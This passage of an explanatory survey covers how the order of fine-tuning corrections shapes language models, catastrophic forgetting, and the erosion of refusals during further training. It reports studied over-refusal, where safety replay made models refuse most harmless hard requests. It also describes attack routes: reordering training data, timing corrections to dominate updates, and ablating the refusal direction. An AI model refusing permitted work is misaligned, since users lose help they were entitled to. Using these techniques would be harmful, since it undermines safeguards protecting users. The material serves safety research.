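Call the corrections A and B, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of their losses at the starting weights $\theta$. If the model learns A first, its weights move to $\theta - \eta g_A$. The step for B starts from there, where B's gradient is no longer $g_B$ but

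$$\nabla L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx g_B - \eta H_B g_A$$

The matrix $H_B$ contains the second derivatives of B's loss. Multiplying it by a small move of the weights gives the resulting change in B's gradient. The two steps together lead to

$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

With B first, the last term is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$ instead. The difference between the two final models is therefore

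$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) calls the interaction between one correction's gradient and the other's second derivatives "entanglement". The difference in the last bracket is called a Lie bracket, and *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) proposes using it as an early warning of catastrophic forgetting.

The difference is zero if the corrections depend on separate weights, so that learning one does not change the other's gradient. It is also zero if the corrections affect each other's gradients equally, as when A and B are the same correction. The difference is usually not zero when corrections share weights and change them in different directions.

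Halving the learning rate cuts the effect of swapping two corrections to a quarter. But 1,000 corrections contain almost 500,000 pairs, and reversing the stream swaps all of them, so the order can still matter in a long stream even when the learning rate is small.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, where positive values mean longer answers and negative values mean shorter ones. Correction A has the target +1 and correction B has the target −1. Each loss is half the squared distance to its target, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5, so each step covers half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, A moves $\theta$ to 0.5, and B then moves it halfway to −1, ending at −0.25. If B comes first, $\theta$ moves to −0.5 and then to +0.25.

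The formula gives the same gap. Here $g_A = -1$, $g_B = 1$ and both second derivatives are 1, so the difference is $0.25 \times (-1 - 1) = -0.5$. The two users' corrections were opposite and equally strong, and the model ended up closer to whichever came last.

### How much a later correction counts

This recency effect has a simple form for longer streams. If $x_t$ is the target of correction number $t$, each step gives

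$$\theta_t = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta\, x_t$$

Every new correction multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by $1-\eta$. A correction $k$ places from the end therefore has weight $\eta(1-\eta)^k$, where $k=0$ for the last one. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the last correction has weight 0.1, the one ten places earlier about 0.035, and the one fifty places earlier about 0.0005. The last 22 corrections carry 90% of the total weight, whether the model has received a hundred corrections or a million.

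A developer can remove the effect in this example by shrinking the steps. Suppose correction $t$ moves the model by $1/t$ of the remaining distance to its target. The first correction then moves the model all the way, the second moves it halfway, and the third moves it a third of the way. The result is the average of the targets, so A and B lead to 0 in either order. If the steps shrink faster than $1/t$, the earliest corrections have the most influence, which is a primacy effect.

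An average follows real changes slowly. If users start to want the opposite after 1,000 corrections towards +1, the average stays above zero until another 1,000 corrections arrive, while a model with constant steps of 0.1 crosses zero after seven. But the constant-step model never settles. If corrections vary at random around a fixed target, its position stays as noisy as an average of 19 corrections, however many it has received.

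These formulas don't describe language models exactly. Steps of $1/t$ make order irrelevant here only because both losses have the same curvature. In a large network, the curvature differs between corrections and changes as the weights move, so shrinking the steps can weaken the recency effect without making every order equivalent.

### What theory predicts for sequences of tasks

Corrections often arrive in blocks, such as a month of corrections about contracts followed by a month about emails. Researchers call each block a task, and much of the theory concerns how well a model still performs earlier tasks at the end of a sequence.

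Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The model has more weights than any task needs, so many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. They assumed that at least one setting fits all the tasks. Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest setting that fits it. They measured forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks trained on so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1.

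When the model learns two tasks once each, forgetting depends on the angle between them. It is zero if the tasks use the same directions in weight space or entirely separate ones. The worst case is at 45 degrees, where forgetting can reach one eighth.

Forgetting can be much worse in long sequences. If the model sees each task once in an arbitrary order, forgetting can approach 1 as the sequence grows. Evron and colleagues proved this with a sequence in which each task closely resembles the one before it. If we draw the model's error as an arrow from the weights that fit every task to the current weights, fitting a similar task turns the arrow slightly but hardly shortens it. After ten tasks that each turn it by 9 degrees, the arrow has turned 90 degrees and kept 88% of its length, nearly all of which is now error on the first task.

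A random order makes such a steady turn unlikely. In the 2022 paper, the limit on expected forgetting under random orders still grew with the number of weights, which made it useless for very large models. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They also proved that a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long enough sequences, even if no task repeats. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) cites a newer limit of $13/\sqrt{k}$ on the expected loss after $k$ tasks. This limit falls below 0.1 only after more than 16,900 tasks, so it guarantees little for a short sequence. With suitable regularisation, the loss under random orders falls at the best rate any method can achieve, according to *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*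 (2025).

A deliberately chosen task order isn't always better than a random one. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random* studied greedy orders, in which a program uses the model's current weights to pick each next task. When no task is repeated, greedy orders cause catastrophic forgetting on some collections of tasks, while random orders of the same tasks would not.

Regular cycles fall between these cases. Many products have them, for example when weekday and weekend users want different things. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that forgetting eventually vanishes under a repeating cycle, but that worst-case forgetting grows with the square of the number of tasks in the cycle. This growth does not occur when the tasks come in random order.

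All these guarantees assume that one setting of the weights fits every task. They cover corrections that are compatible but interfere with each other. User corrections often violate this assumption. In the half-way example, no value of $\theta$ satisfies both A and B, so reordering them can't resolve the conflict. Online learning theory has guarantees that hold for any order, but they limit regret rather than forgetting.

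#### Typical tasks last, similar tasks apart

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived a formula for the final error over all tasks in a linear model. The formula separates the effect of where a pair of similar tasks falls in the sequence from the effect of how far apart the two tasks are there.

The formula becomes simple arithmetic if the correct output for every task is 1. Take three tasks in a chain. A and B have a similarity of 0.5, as do B and C, while A and C have only 0.25. Whenever the model learns a task, its output on that task moves to 1, and its outputs on the other tasks move in proportion to their similarity. The table gives the outputs for A, B and C after each stage:

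| Order | After one task | After two tasks | After three tasks | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.25, 1, 0.5 | 1.375, 1.25, 1 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.19, 0.88, 1 | 1.25, 1, 1.06 | 0.07 |

The error arises because each later lesson pushes an answer that was already right a little too far. The order A, C, B has about a third of the error because the model already performs well on B before that lesson, so it needs only a small last step.

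This order follows both rules that Li and Hiratani propose. The most typical task, B, comes last, and neighbouring tasks differ as much as possible. In their example of five tasks in a chain, going straight along the chain was among the worst orders, and the best and worst orders differed about sevenfold. In their tests on small image-recognition networks with three standard datasets, both rules beat random orders and their own reversals. The results fit an earlier experiment by Bell and Lawrence, who found that the roughest path through the tasks worked better than the smoothest, contrary to their expectations.

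*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) suggests the opposite about spacing. In a sequence with two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, forgetting increased as the similar tasks moved further apart. The best spacing is still unsettled because the two papers use different models and measures. Li and Hiratani count the final error on all tasks, including any that the model never learned well. Their rules also require a developer to have all the tasks in advance, and they haven't tested the rules on language models.

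### Experiments that change only the order

The cleanest evidence from language models comes from Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on two kinds of questions and answers about neuroscience papers, one kind after the other, then repeated the training in the reverse order with the same examples, number of steps and random seeds. For comparison, they also trained models on the two kinds shuffled together.

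One pair combined definitions with critiques of research methods. Each test question required two pieces of evidence to answer. Training on definitions last gave an accuracy 9.55 percentage points higher than training on them first and 7.75 points higher than shuffling, so shuffling was only about 1.8 points better than training on definitions first. The gap between the two block orders was 8.21 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 9.62 points in an 8-billion-parameter model.

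Recency explains at least part of this gap. The standard training schedule shrinks the learning rate towards the end, so the model takes smaller steps on the last block. When Siboni and Rostami kept the learning rate constant, the gap grew from 9.55 to 15.12 points.

However, the researchers could not predict order effects in general. They used separate runs to estimate how much each kind of example helped or hurt performance on each test, and recorded a prediction that the more helpful kind should come last. The prediction held for one of five pairs. For definitions paired with multiple-choice questions, the predicted order scored 5.51 points lower, and the other three pairs showed no clear difference. With three runs per order, the experiment could miss gaps of less than about two points. It also relied on an automatic score that judged whether answers were correct by their similarity to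 another model's answers. Still, a gap of nearly ten points that recurs at three model sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

Order can matter even without blocks. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) describes an experiment that trained 100 models, using ten small sets of training sentences and ten shuffles of each. Shuffling alone caused large differences in translation quality. A developer who trains once on a few hundred corrections and likes the result may partly have been lucky with the shuffle.

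Average scores can hide the effect of order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared orders of training text for models with 14 to 410 million parameters. One order improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 points on average, but the benefit disappeared in the largest model, and no order improved accuracy broadly. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) tried all six orders of three text collections and found that the amount of forgetting in ordinary models varied substantially with the order.

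Some studies claim an order effect without isolating one. In *The Order Matters*, Keramati and Warschauer (2026) trained a model to judge parts of student essays, one part at a time, in the order in which students write them. It scored 87% on conclusions and 42% on statements of position, while a model trained on shuffled data scored 80% and 57%. They tried no other fixed order, so the experiment compares training on one part at a time with shuffled training, not one order with another. The sequential model's score on openings also equals that of a model trained only on openings, which suggests that they tested each part right after training on it, before later training could make the model forget it.

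### Traces of order inside the model

A model may answer equally well about two facts it learned months apart and still represent them differently. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for such differences in Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings, so that the model couldn't know anything about them beforehand, and then taught it facts about these people in six stages.

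The researchers next trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe could distinguish names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including names left out of the probe's training data. When the researchers averaged the activations for each stage, the six averages lined up in the order of training. Retraining the model on an earlier stage moved that stage's average to the most recent end of the line.

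They next trained the model for 30 more passes on all six stages mixed together. Probe accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model still held some information about the original order.

A trace that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model extra training to report which training stage an unfamiliar name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time, so the model does have access to this information. But probe accuracy doesn't show whether a model prefers recently learned facts when two corrections conflict.

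### Combining updates one at a time or together

Developers can avoid training on corrections in sequence by training separate updates from the same starting model and then merging them. If they merge the updates by simple addition, the result is the same in any order. But the updates can interfere with each other, and methods that remove this interference may make the result depend on order again.

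*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) merged eight image-recognition models, each fine-tuned for a different task. The method finds the main directions in which each fine-tuning update changes the model, then removes from every update the parts that overlap with the main directions of the other seven. This joint version averaged 88.03% accuracy over the eight tasks.

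In the sequential version, the program compares each update only with those before it, so the first update stays whole, while the eighth loses whatever overlaps with the previous seven. Average accuracy fell to 69.64%. The model kept 99.59% accuracy on handwritten digits, an early task, but only 36.14% on recognising scenes, a late one. Position alone doesn't explain the difference between early and late tasks, because scenes are harder to begin with and Xia reports only one sequence. The 18-point drop in average accuracy is due to merging in sequence, since both versions used the same eight models.

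This result doesn't carry over to language models. On eight language tasks, Xia's joint method scored 31.43, well below the 59.70 from adding scaled-down updates. Joint merging removes order effects, but the merged model can still perform poorly.

### Whether order can carry information

If the order of corrections changes a model, someone might exploit that. According to LeDoux, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could degrade or manipulate a model by reordering its training data without altering the examples themselves. Inspecting the examples one by one would not reveal such an attack.

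LeDoux argues that models can learn something from the order of their training examples that no individual example contains. All the models in the test were trained on the same 0.3% of possible problems in arithmetic modulo 9,973. With two orders that stayed the same on every pass, the models reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen problems, after 487 and 659 passes. When the examples were reshuffled for every pass, accuracy was still 0.30% after 5,000 passes. An order designed to be harmful prevented learning altogether.

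This very large contrast is strong evidence that order caused the difference in this task, but much weaker evidence about the effect of order in user corrections. The successful models saw the same sequence hundreds of times, so small effects of order could build up in one direction, whereas a model normally sees a stream of corrections only once. Arithmetic with remainders also has a regular, repeating structure that a sequence of examples can mirror. One of the successful orders was random and differed from ordinary shuffling only in being repeated.

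LeDoux also measured how much of the gradient depended on order and found about 85% in every condition, including those where the models learned almost nothing. The figure therefore doesn't show how much order contributes to what a model learns.

The attack that Shumailov and colleagues described requires control over the training pipeline, which ordinary users don't have. But users choose when to send their corrections. With constant steps of 0.1, someone who supplied the last 22 corrections before a release would have 90% of the influence in the one-number model, even if thousands of people had sent corrections earlier.

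### What shuffling can and cannot fix

Take 50 corrections towards +1 and 50 towards −1, again with steps of 0.1 from a starting point of 0. The final position depends heavily on how they are arranged:

| Arrangement | Final position |
|---|---:|
| All +1 first, then all −1 | −0.99 |
| All −1 first, then all +1 | +0.99 |
| Alternating, with −1 last | −0.05 |
| Random order | typically about 0.2 from zero |

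Shuffling removes the systematic advantage of coming last, though any particular shuffle still favours one side a little. Interleaving, which alternates between sources, reduces this remaining bias because neither side's corrections can cluster at the end. Order within a batch has no effect if the program computes all the batch's gradients at the same weights and averages them.

A live stream allows only part of this, because the developer can't mix today's corrections with ones users haven't written yet. Collecting corrections over a window of a few hours, as Cursor does for Composer, removes order within each window but not between windows. A longer window would mix more corrections, but users would wait longer for any improvement.

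When users respond to what the current version wrote, early updates help determine which corrections arrive later. For example, the next users may complain about missing detail if the model first learns to be brief, or about length if it first learns to be thorough. Reordering the log afterwards therefore doesn't show what users would have written to a different version.

Replay mixes stored examples into later training, which partly shuffles old and new data. It can also bring back preferences that users have since abandoned. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows, in a theoretical model, that task order affects forgetting even when the learner replays all earlier data. In that model, starting with the tasks that have the clearest signal reduces forgetting.

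Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, so the model learns these refusals before it learns from any user corrections. Developers can change this order only by mixing refusal examples back in with the corrections, because shuffling the corrections alone still leaves the refusals before them.

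## Loss of safety behaviour during further training

Training on user corrections can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during new training, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". They taught a small network sums with the number 1, then sums with the number 2, and the network soon got the earlier sums wrong.

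### Refusal as the old task

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat refusal as the old task and a customer's fine-tuning examples as the new one. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss on examples of refusal, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after safety training, and $\theta^*$ the weights after the customer's training. The aim is to keep

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

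Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the customer's examples. Nothing in it keeps $L_{\text{safe}}$ low, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests even if none of the examples show it complying with one.

In their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on their own machines and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Both models carried out more harmful requests after training on ordinary instructions and answers.

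Later work shows that the loss depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. Alssum and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse, then fine-tuned it on one harmless task at a time. Harmful compliance reached 66.0% after school maths problems and 46.4% after Python coding, but only 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) safety-trained five models and then fine-tuned them on maths, with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions, measured by KL divergence. Scores fell less in the larger models, which had up to 32 billion parameters.

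### Why refusals are easy to lose

A common explanation for the loss of safety behaviour is that refusals depend on their first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a phrase such as "I can't help with that", and that the rest of the reply follows from the opening.

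Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time and an answer 5% of the time. If later training raises the log-odds of an answer by 2, the share of replies that open with an answer rises to 28%, and if it raises them by 3, the share rises to 51%. Training on solved maths problems and code raises these log-odds because those examples all open with an answer.

This fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' finding that repeated self-distillation changed the opening tokens most. But it doesn't explain why the damage varied so much between tasks. The film-review examples also open with an answer, yet they did far less damage than the maths problems.

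*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a second explanation, from Ji and colleagues (2025). A model learns from far more text before safety training than during it, and almost any further training lets the earlier behaviour return. Ji and colleagues found that this tendency grows with model size, whereas Sabbaghi and colleagues found that larger models lost less. Both findings could be true, because Sabbaghi and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far, and the same training may move some models further than others.

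Sabbaghi and colleagues blame the original safety training for finding fragile solutions, where refusals score well but a small move in any direction lowers the score. They change the goal of that training from the average reward $r$ to

$$J = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

where a small $\lambda$ gives bad replies more weight. Suppose an uneven model earns a safety reward of 1 on 90% of its replies and 0 on the rest, while a steady model always earns 0.88. The average reward favours the uneven model. With $\lambda = 0.2$, $J$ is about 0.45 for the uneven model and 0.88 for the steady one. The reasoning is that later training does most harm by making bad replies more probable, and the steady model has none to amplify.

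Models trained this way kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on instructions or maths, and they learned the maths equally well. The method also helped a maths model keep more of its skill when it was later trained on code. Its accuracy on maths fell from 73.0% to 42.3% if it had first been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only to 64.5% if it had been trained with the new goal. The approach is attractive because whoever fine-tunes the model later doesn't have to do anything differently.

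### Three harmless tasks in six orders

A model that learns from its users goes through many rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested what happens over three. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. After each task, they merged the adapter into the model and trained a new adapter for the next task. They ran all six possible orders. The table gives the final harmful compliance rates:

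| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, German, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| German, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, German | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, German | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| German, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, German, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Average of the six orders | 68.7% | 33.5% |

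Every training order left both models less safe than they were at the start. The science questions did the most damage when they came last, leaving Llama's rate at 47.7% on average. When they came first, they raised it only from 5.8% to 10.4%. Training on code last sometimes repaired part of the damage. When Mistral trained on science, then German, then code, its rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the code stage.

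These differences are too large to be due to chance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the sequence of code, German and then science with three random seeds, and the results had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 points on Llama. The experiment doesn't explain why putting science questions last was so harmful, so it gives developers no rule for choosing a safe order.

Models also lost safety behaviour when the task stayed the same. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado divided 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on each part in turn. Harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 points on Llama. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, was more resistant. Across the six orders of the original tasks, its harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%, and to 15.4% in the worst order.

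Guo and colleagues found much less order dependence. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in all six orders, and its safety score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9 each time. But this score is the average of three measures: refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Losing every refusal could lower it by at most 33 points, and it fell by more than 46, so truthfulness or bias must have worsened as well. Averaging can also shrink differences between orders. Llama-3's 32-point range in harmful compliance would become about 11 points in such an average. That is still larger than Guo and colleagues' 4.4-point range, so the choice of models and tasks probably matters too.

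Some of the caution Llama-3 lost was excessive. In tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the original model refused 72.4% of the harder harmless requests. After the three tasks, it refused 12.3% on average. A developer who measured only over-refusal would have recorded a large improvement. The model may still have recognised dangerous requests but become more willing to answer doubtful ones.

### Replaying refusals or matching the original model

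A developer can mix stored safety examples into each round of training, but must still decide what the model should learn from them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 prompts to every 5,000 task examples and compared two targets:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha L_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the supplied answers, which are refusals for harmful prompts and helpful responses for harmless ones. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the average squared difference between the current and original models' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities) on the same examples. With $\alpha = 0$, the model learns only from the supplied answers, and with $\beta = 0$, it learns only to match the original model's logits.

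The table gives averages over three of the six orders:

| Model and protection | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, hard set | Over-refusal, easier set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral, output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
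| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama, no protection | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama, supplied answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama, output matching | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

The supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the hard harmless requests, and both models refused about a quarter of the easier ones. The users who supplied the code and science examples hadn't asked for more refusals, so from their perspective the safeguard caused drift.

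Output matching kept both models close to their original behaviour. Llama still carried out few harmful requests, but it also continued to refuse most of the hard harmless ones. Mistral still carried out almost half of the harmful requests. Matching therefore makes sense if the developer is satisfied with the original model. A developer who starts with a model like Mistral has to teach it new refusals and check for side effects, such as refusing more harmless requests.

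The balance of harmful and harmless prompts affects over-refusal. Using both losses, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced the usual 70–30 split with equal numbers of each. In the two orders they tested on Mistral, over-refusal on the hard set fell by 11 to 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

Using both losses also made the order of tasks matter much less. Across all six orders, final harmful compliance stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama. The models learned their tasks about as well as before. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every kind of protection and with none, so a customer who tested only task performance wouldn't notice these differences in safety.

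### Why keeping the refusal direction is not enough

Some researchers look for refusals inside the model. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models and found that a single direction in their internal activations largely controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. They then scale the result to length 1, which gives $\hat r$, and can remove it from any activation $x$:

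$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction stopped nearly all refusals. If refusal depends on one direction, a developer might hope to protect that behaviour by checking that the direction stays the same.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this check can mislead. They measured the cosine between each final model's refusal direction and the original one, where 1 means no rotation. On Mistral, output matching gave a cosine of 0.976, a rotation of about 13 degrees, and the model complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. The supplied answers rotated the direction by about 44 degrees and cut harmful compliance to 1.0%. Training without protection rotated it almost as far, about 43 degrees, and compliance rose to 69.6%.

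A developer who sees the refusal direction rotate can conclude that refusals now work differently, but not whether the model has become safer or more dangerous. If the original model has poor refusals, preserving the direction also preserves that weakness.

The direction can also stop controlling refusal. In tests with 60 prompts, removing it from the original Llama eliminated 69% of the refusals. After training with the supplied answers, removing the new model's own direction eliminated only 6%. Refusal may have spread over several directions or may depend on another layer, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined only one layer in each model. In either case, a developer who monitored only that direction would know little about the model's refusals.

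### Other ways to keep refusals

Alssum and colleagues compared six methods from research on catastrophic forgetting. One was output matching, which trained the model to match the safety-trained model's logits on stored refusals. Another replayed refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update to stop the model from memorising them.

*Elastic weight consolidation* stores no examples. It penalises changes to weights that matter for refusals:

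$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

where $F_i$ estimates the importance of weight $i$. *Learning without forgetting* compares the current model's internal state with the safe model's on the customer's own examples, and penalises the difference.

*Gradient projection* modifies each training step. If the gradient for the task is $(1, -1)$ and the gradient for refusals is $(0, 1)$, a step along the task gradient improves the task but makes refusals worse. The method removes the conflicting part and uses $(1, 0)$. Finally, *model merging* trains normally and then combines the weight changes from safety training and task training.

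The table gives results for the safety-trained Llama 2 7B. The task scores are the percentages of maths and coding problems that the model solved:

| Method | Harmful compliance after maths | Maths score | Harmful compliance after code | Code score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| Output matching | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Replay with unlearning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
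| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| Model merging | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |

Output matching looks far better here than in the Mistral experiment, but the results are consistent. Alssum and colleagues first trained their model on 10,000 safety examples, so the logits it had to match came from a model that already refused well.

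The methods that used stored safety data did best on harmless tasks, but that advantage didn't always last when the customer's data contained harmful examples. With 10% harmful examples in the maths data, harmful compliance reached 16.6% with gradient projection, compared with 2.3% for output matching and 2.7% for learning without forgetting. At 20%, learning without forgetting also failed, with a rate of 55.6% compared with 3.5% for output matching. However, at the 10% level, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious with output matching, compared with 3.0% with learning without forgetting.

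#### Choosing which refusals to add

If stored examples help, a developer needs to know which ones and how many. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples. They found that refusals of harmful requests helped more than other safe replies, such as harmless answers to harmful questions, so they chose refusals covering different kinds of harm.

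A separate model rated the replies to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average was 2.37:

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over kinds of harm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most at 100 to 250 examples and hardly mattered at 1,000. The best selection of 100 examples, which used a different rule, cut the harm score by 41%. Those examples made up 0.5% of the training data, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 0.05%.

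Over-refusal rose as Pham and colleagues added more examples. This may partly explain the high over-refusal that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found, since stored examples made up 9% of their training data. They didn't try smaller amounts, so it isn't clear how much over-refusal a developer could avoid by using fewer stored examples.

#### Protecting refusals over several rounds

SafeAnchor is a method for preserving a model's safety behaviour during repeated training. Guo and colleagues use 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that most affect the model's responses to those examples. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the variation. The program removes most of the part of each task update that lies along these directions, and recalculates the directions after every round. It also tests refusals on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate falls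 more than 5% below the original rate, the program replays safety examples for 200 steps.

After training on medicine, law and code, the safety score was 85.2 with protection and 43.6 without it, down from 91.4 originally. Protection lowered the average score on the three tasks by only 1.3 points. Most of the benefit came from removing the conflicting directions. Mixing 10% safety data into each round, without the rest of the method, gave a safety score of only 64.8.

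The protection still wore down gradually. When Guo and colleagues added finance and science to the training, the score fell to 81.6, a loss of about two points per round. If that rate continued, another ten rounds would lower the score by about 20 points. One possible reason is that SafeAnchor penalises departures from the model as it was before the current round, so the reference changes each round. Only the check on refusals compares the model with the original.

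Guo and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, so SafeAnchor's high score could partly reflect a model that refuses more often. Their safety examples include harmless prompts with helpful answers, but so did the examples that made Mistral refuse two thirds of hard harmless requests.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

All these methods try to repair supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning needs less repair because it causes less forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, in dozens of runs that used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with different settings. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their general knowledge, reasoning and coding ability than fine-tuned models that were equally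 good at the new task.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives answer A 40% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Rewarding correct answers preserves the ratio of A to B, so the model moves towards 80% A and 20% B, where its KL divergence from the original is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If supervised examples always give B, the model moves towards 100% B, where the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Both models answer correctly, but the supervised one has changed much more.

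KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed supervised labels that required the smallest possible change, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the data move the model, and reinforcement learning is one way to keep that distance short. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) cites other studies that also attribute forgetting to data that the model didn't produce.

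None of the tests in *RL's Razor* measured refusals, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) did. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths or code, where a program could check the answers. On average, harmful compliance fell by 3.2 points. In two models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, it rose by about 25 points.

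That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models had different starting points and training data. One of the models trained by reinforcement learning began as a maths model that complied with 62.6% of the prompts in the largest test set, so it had few refusals to lose. The fairest comparison uses the four versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the same test set, reinforcement learning did some damage, but less than supervised training. The original complied with 9.9% of the prompts, the version trained by reinforcement learning with 15.7%, and the supervised versions with 27.5% and 50.3%.

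Cho and colleagues also proved that safety stays the same if the reward has no statistical connection with safety. A reward for correct sums may come close to meeting that condition, but user approval often won't. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time, and users approve of 30% of refusals and 90% of harmful answers. With approval as the reward and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy under their formula carries out the request 69% of the time, up from 10%. This training removes most of the refusals even though it is on-policy and uses a fixed reference model.

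Sabbaghi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on helpfulness ratings also eroded safety. In the progressive misalignment experiments, on-policy self-distillation eroded it without any harmful examples.

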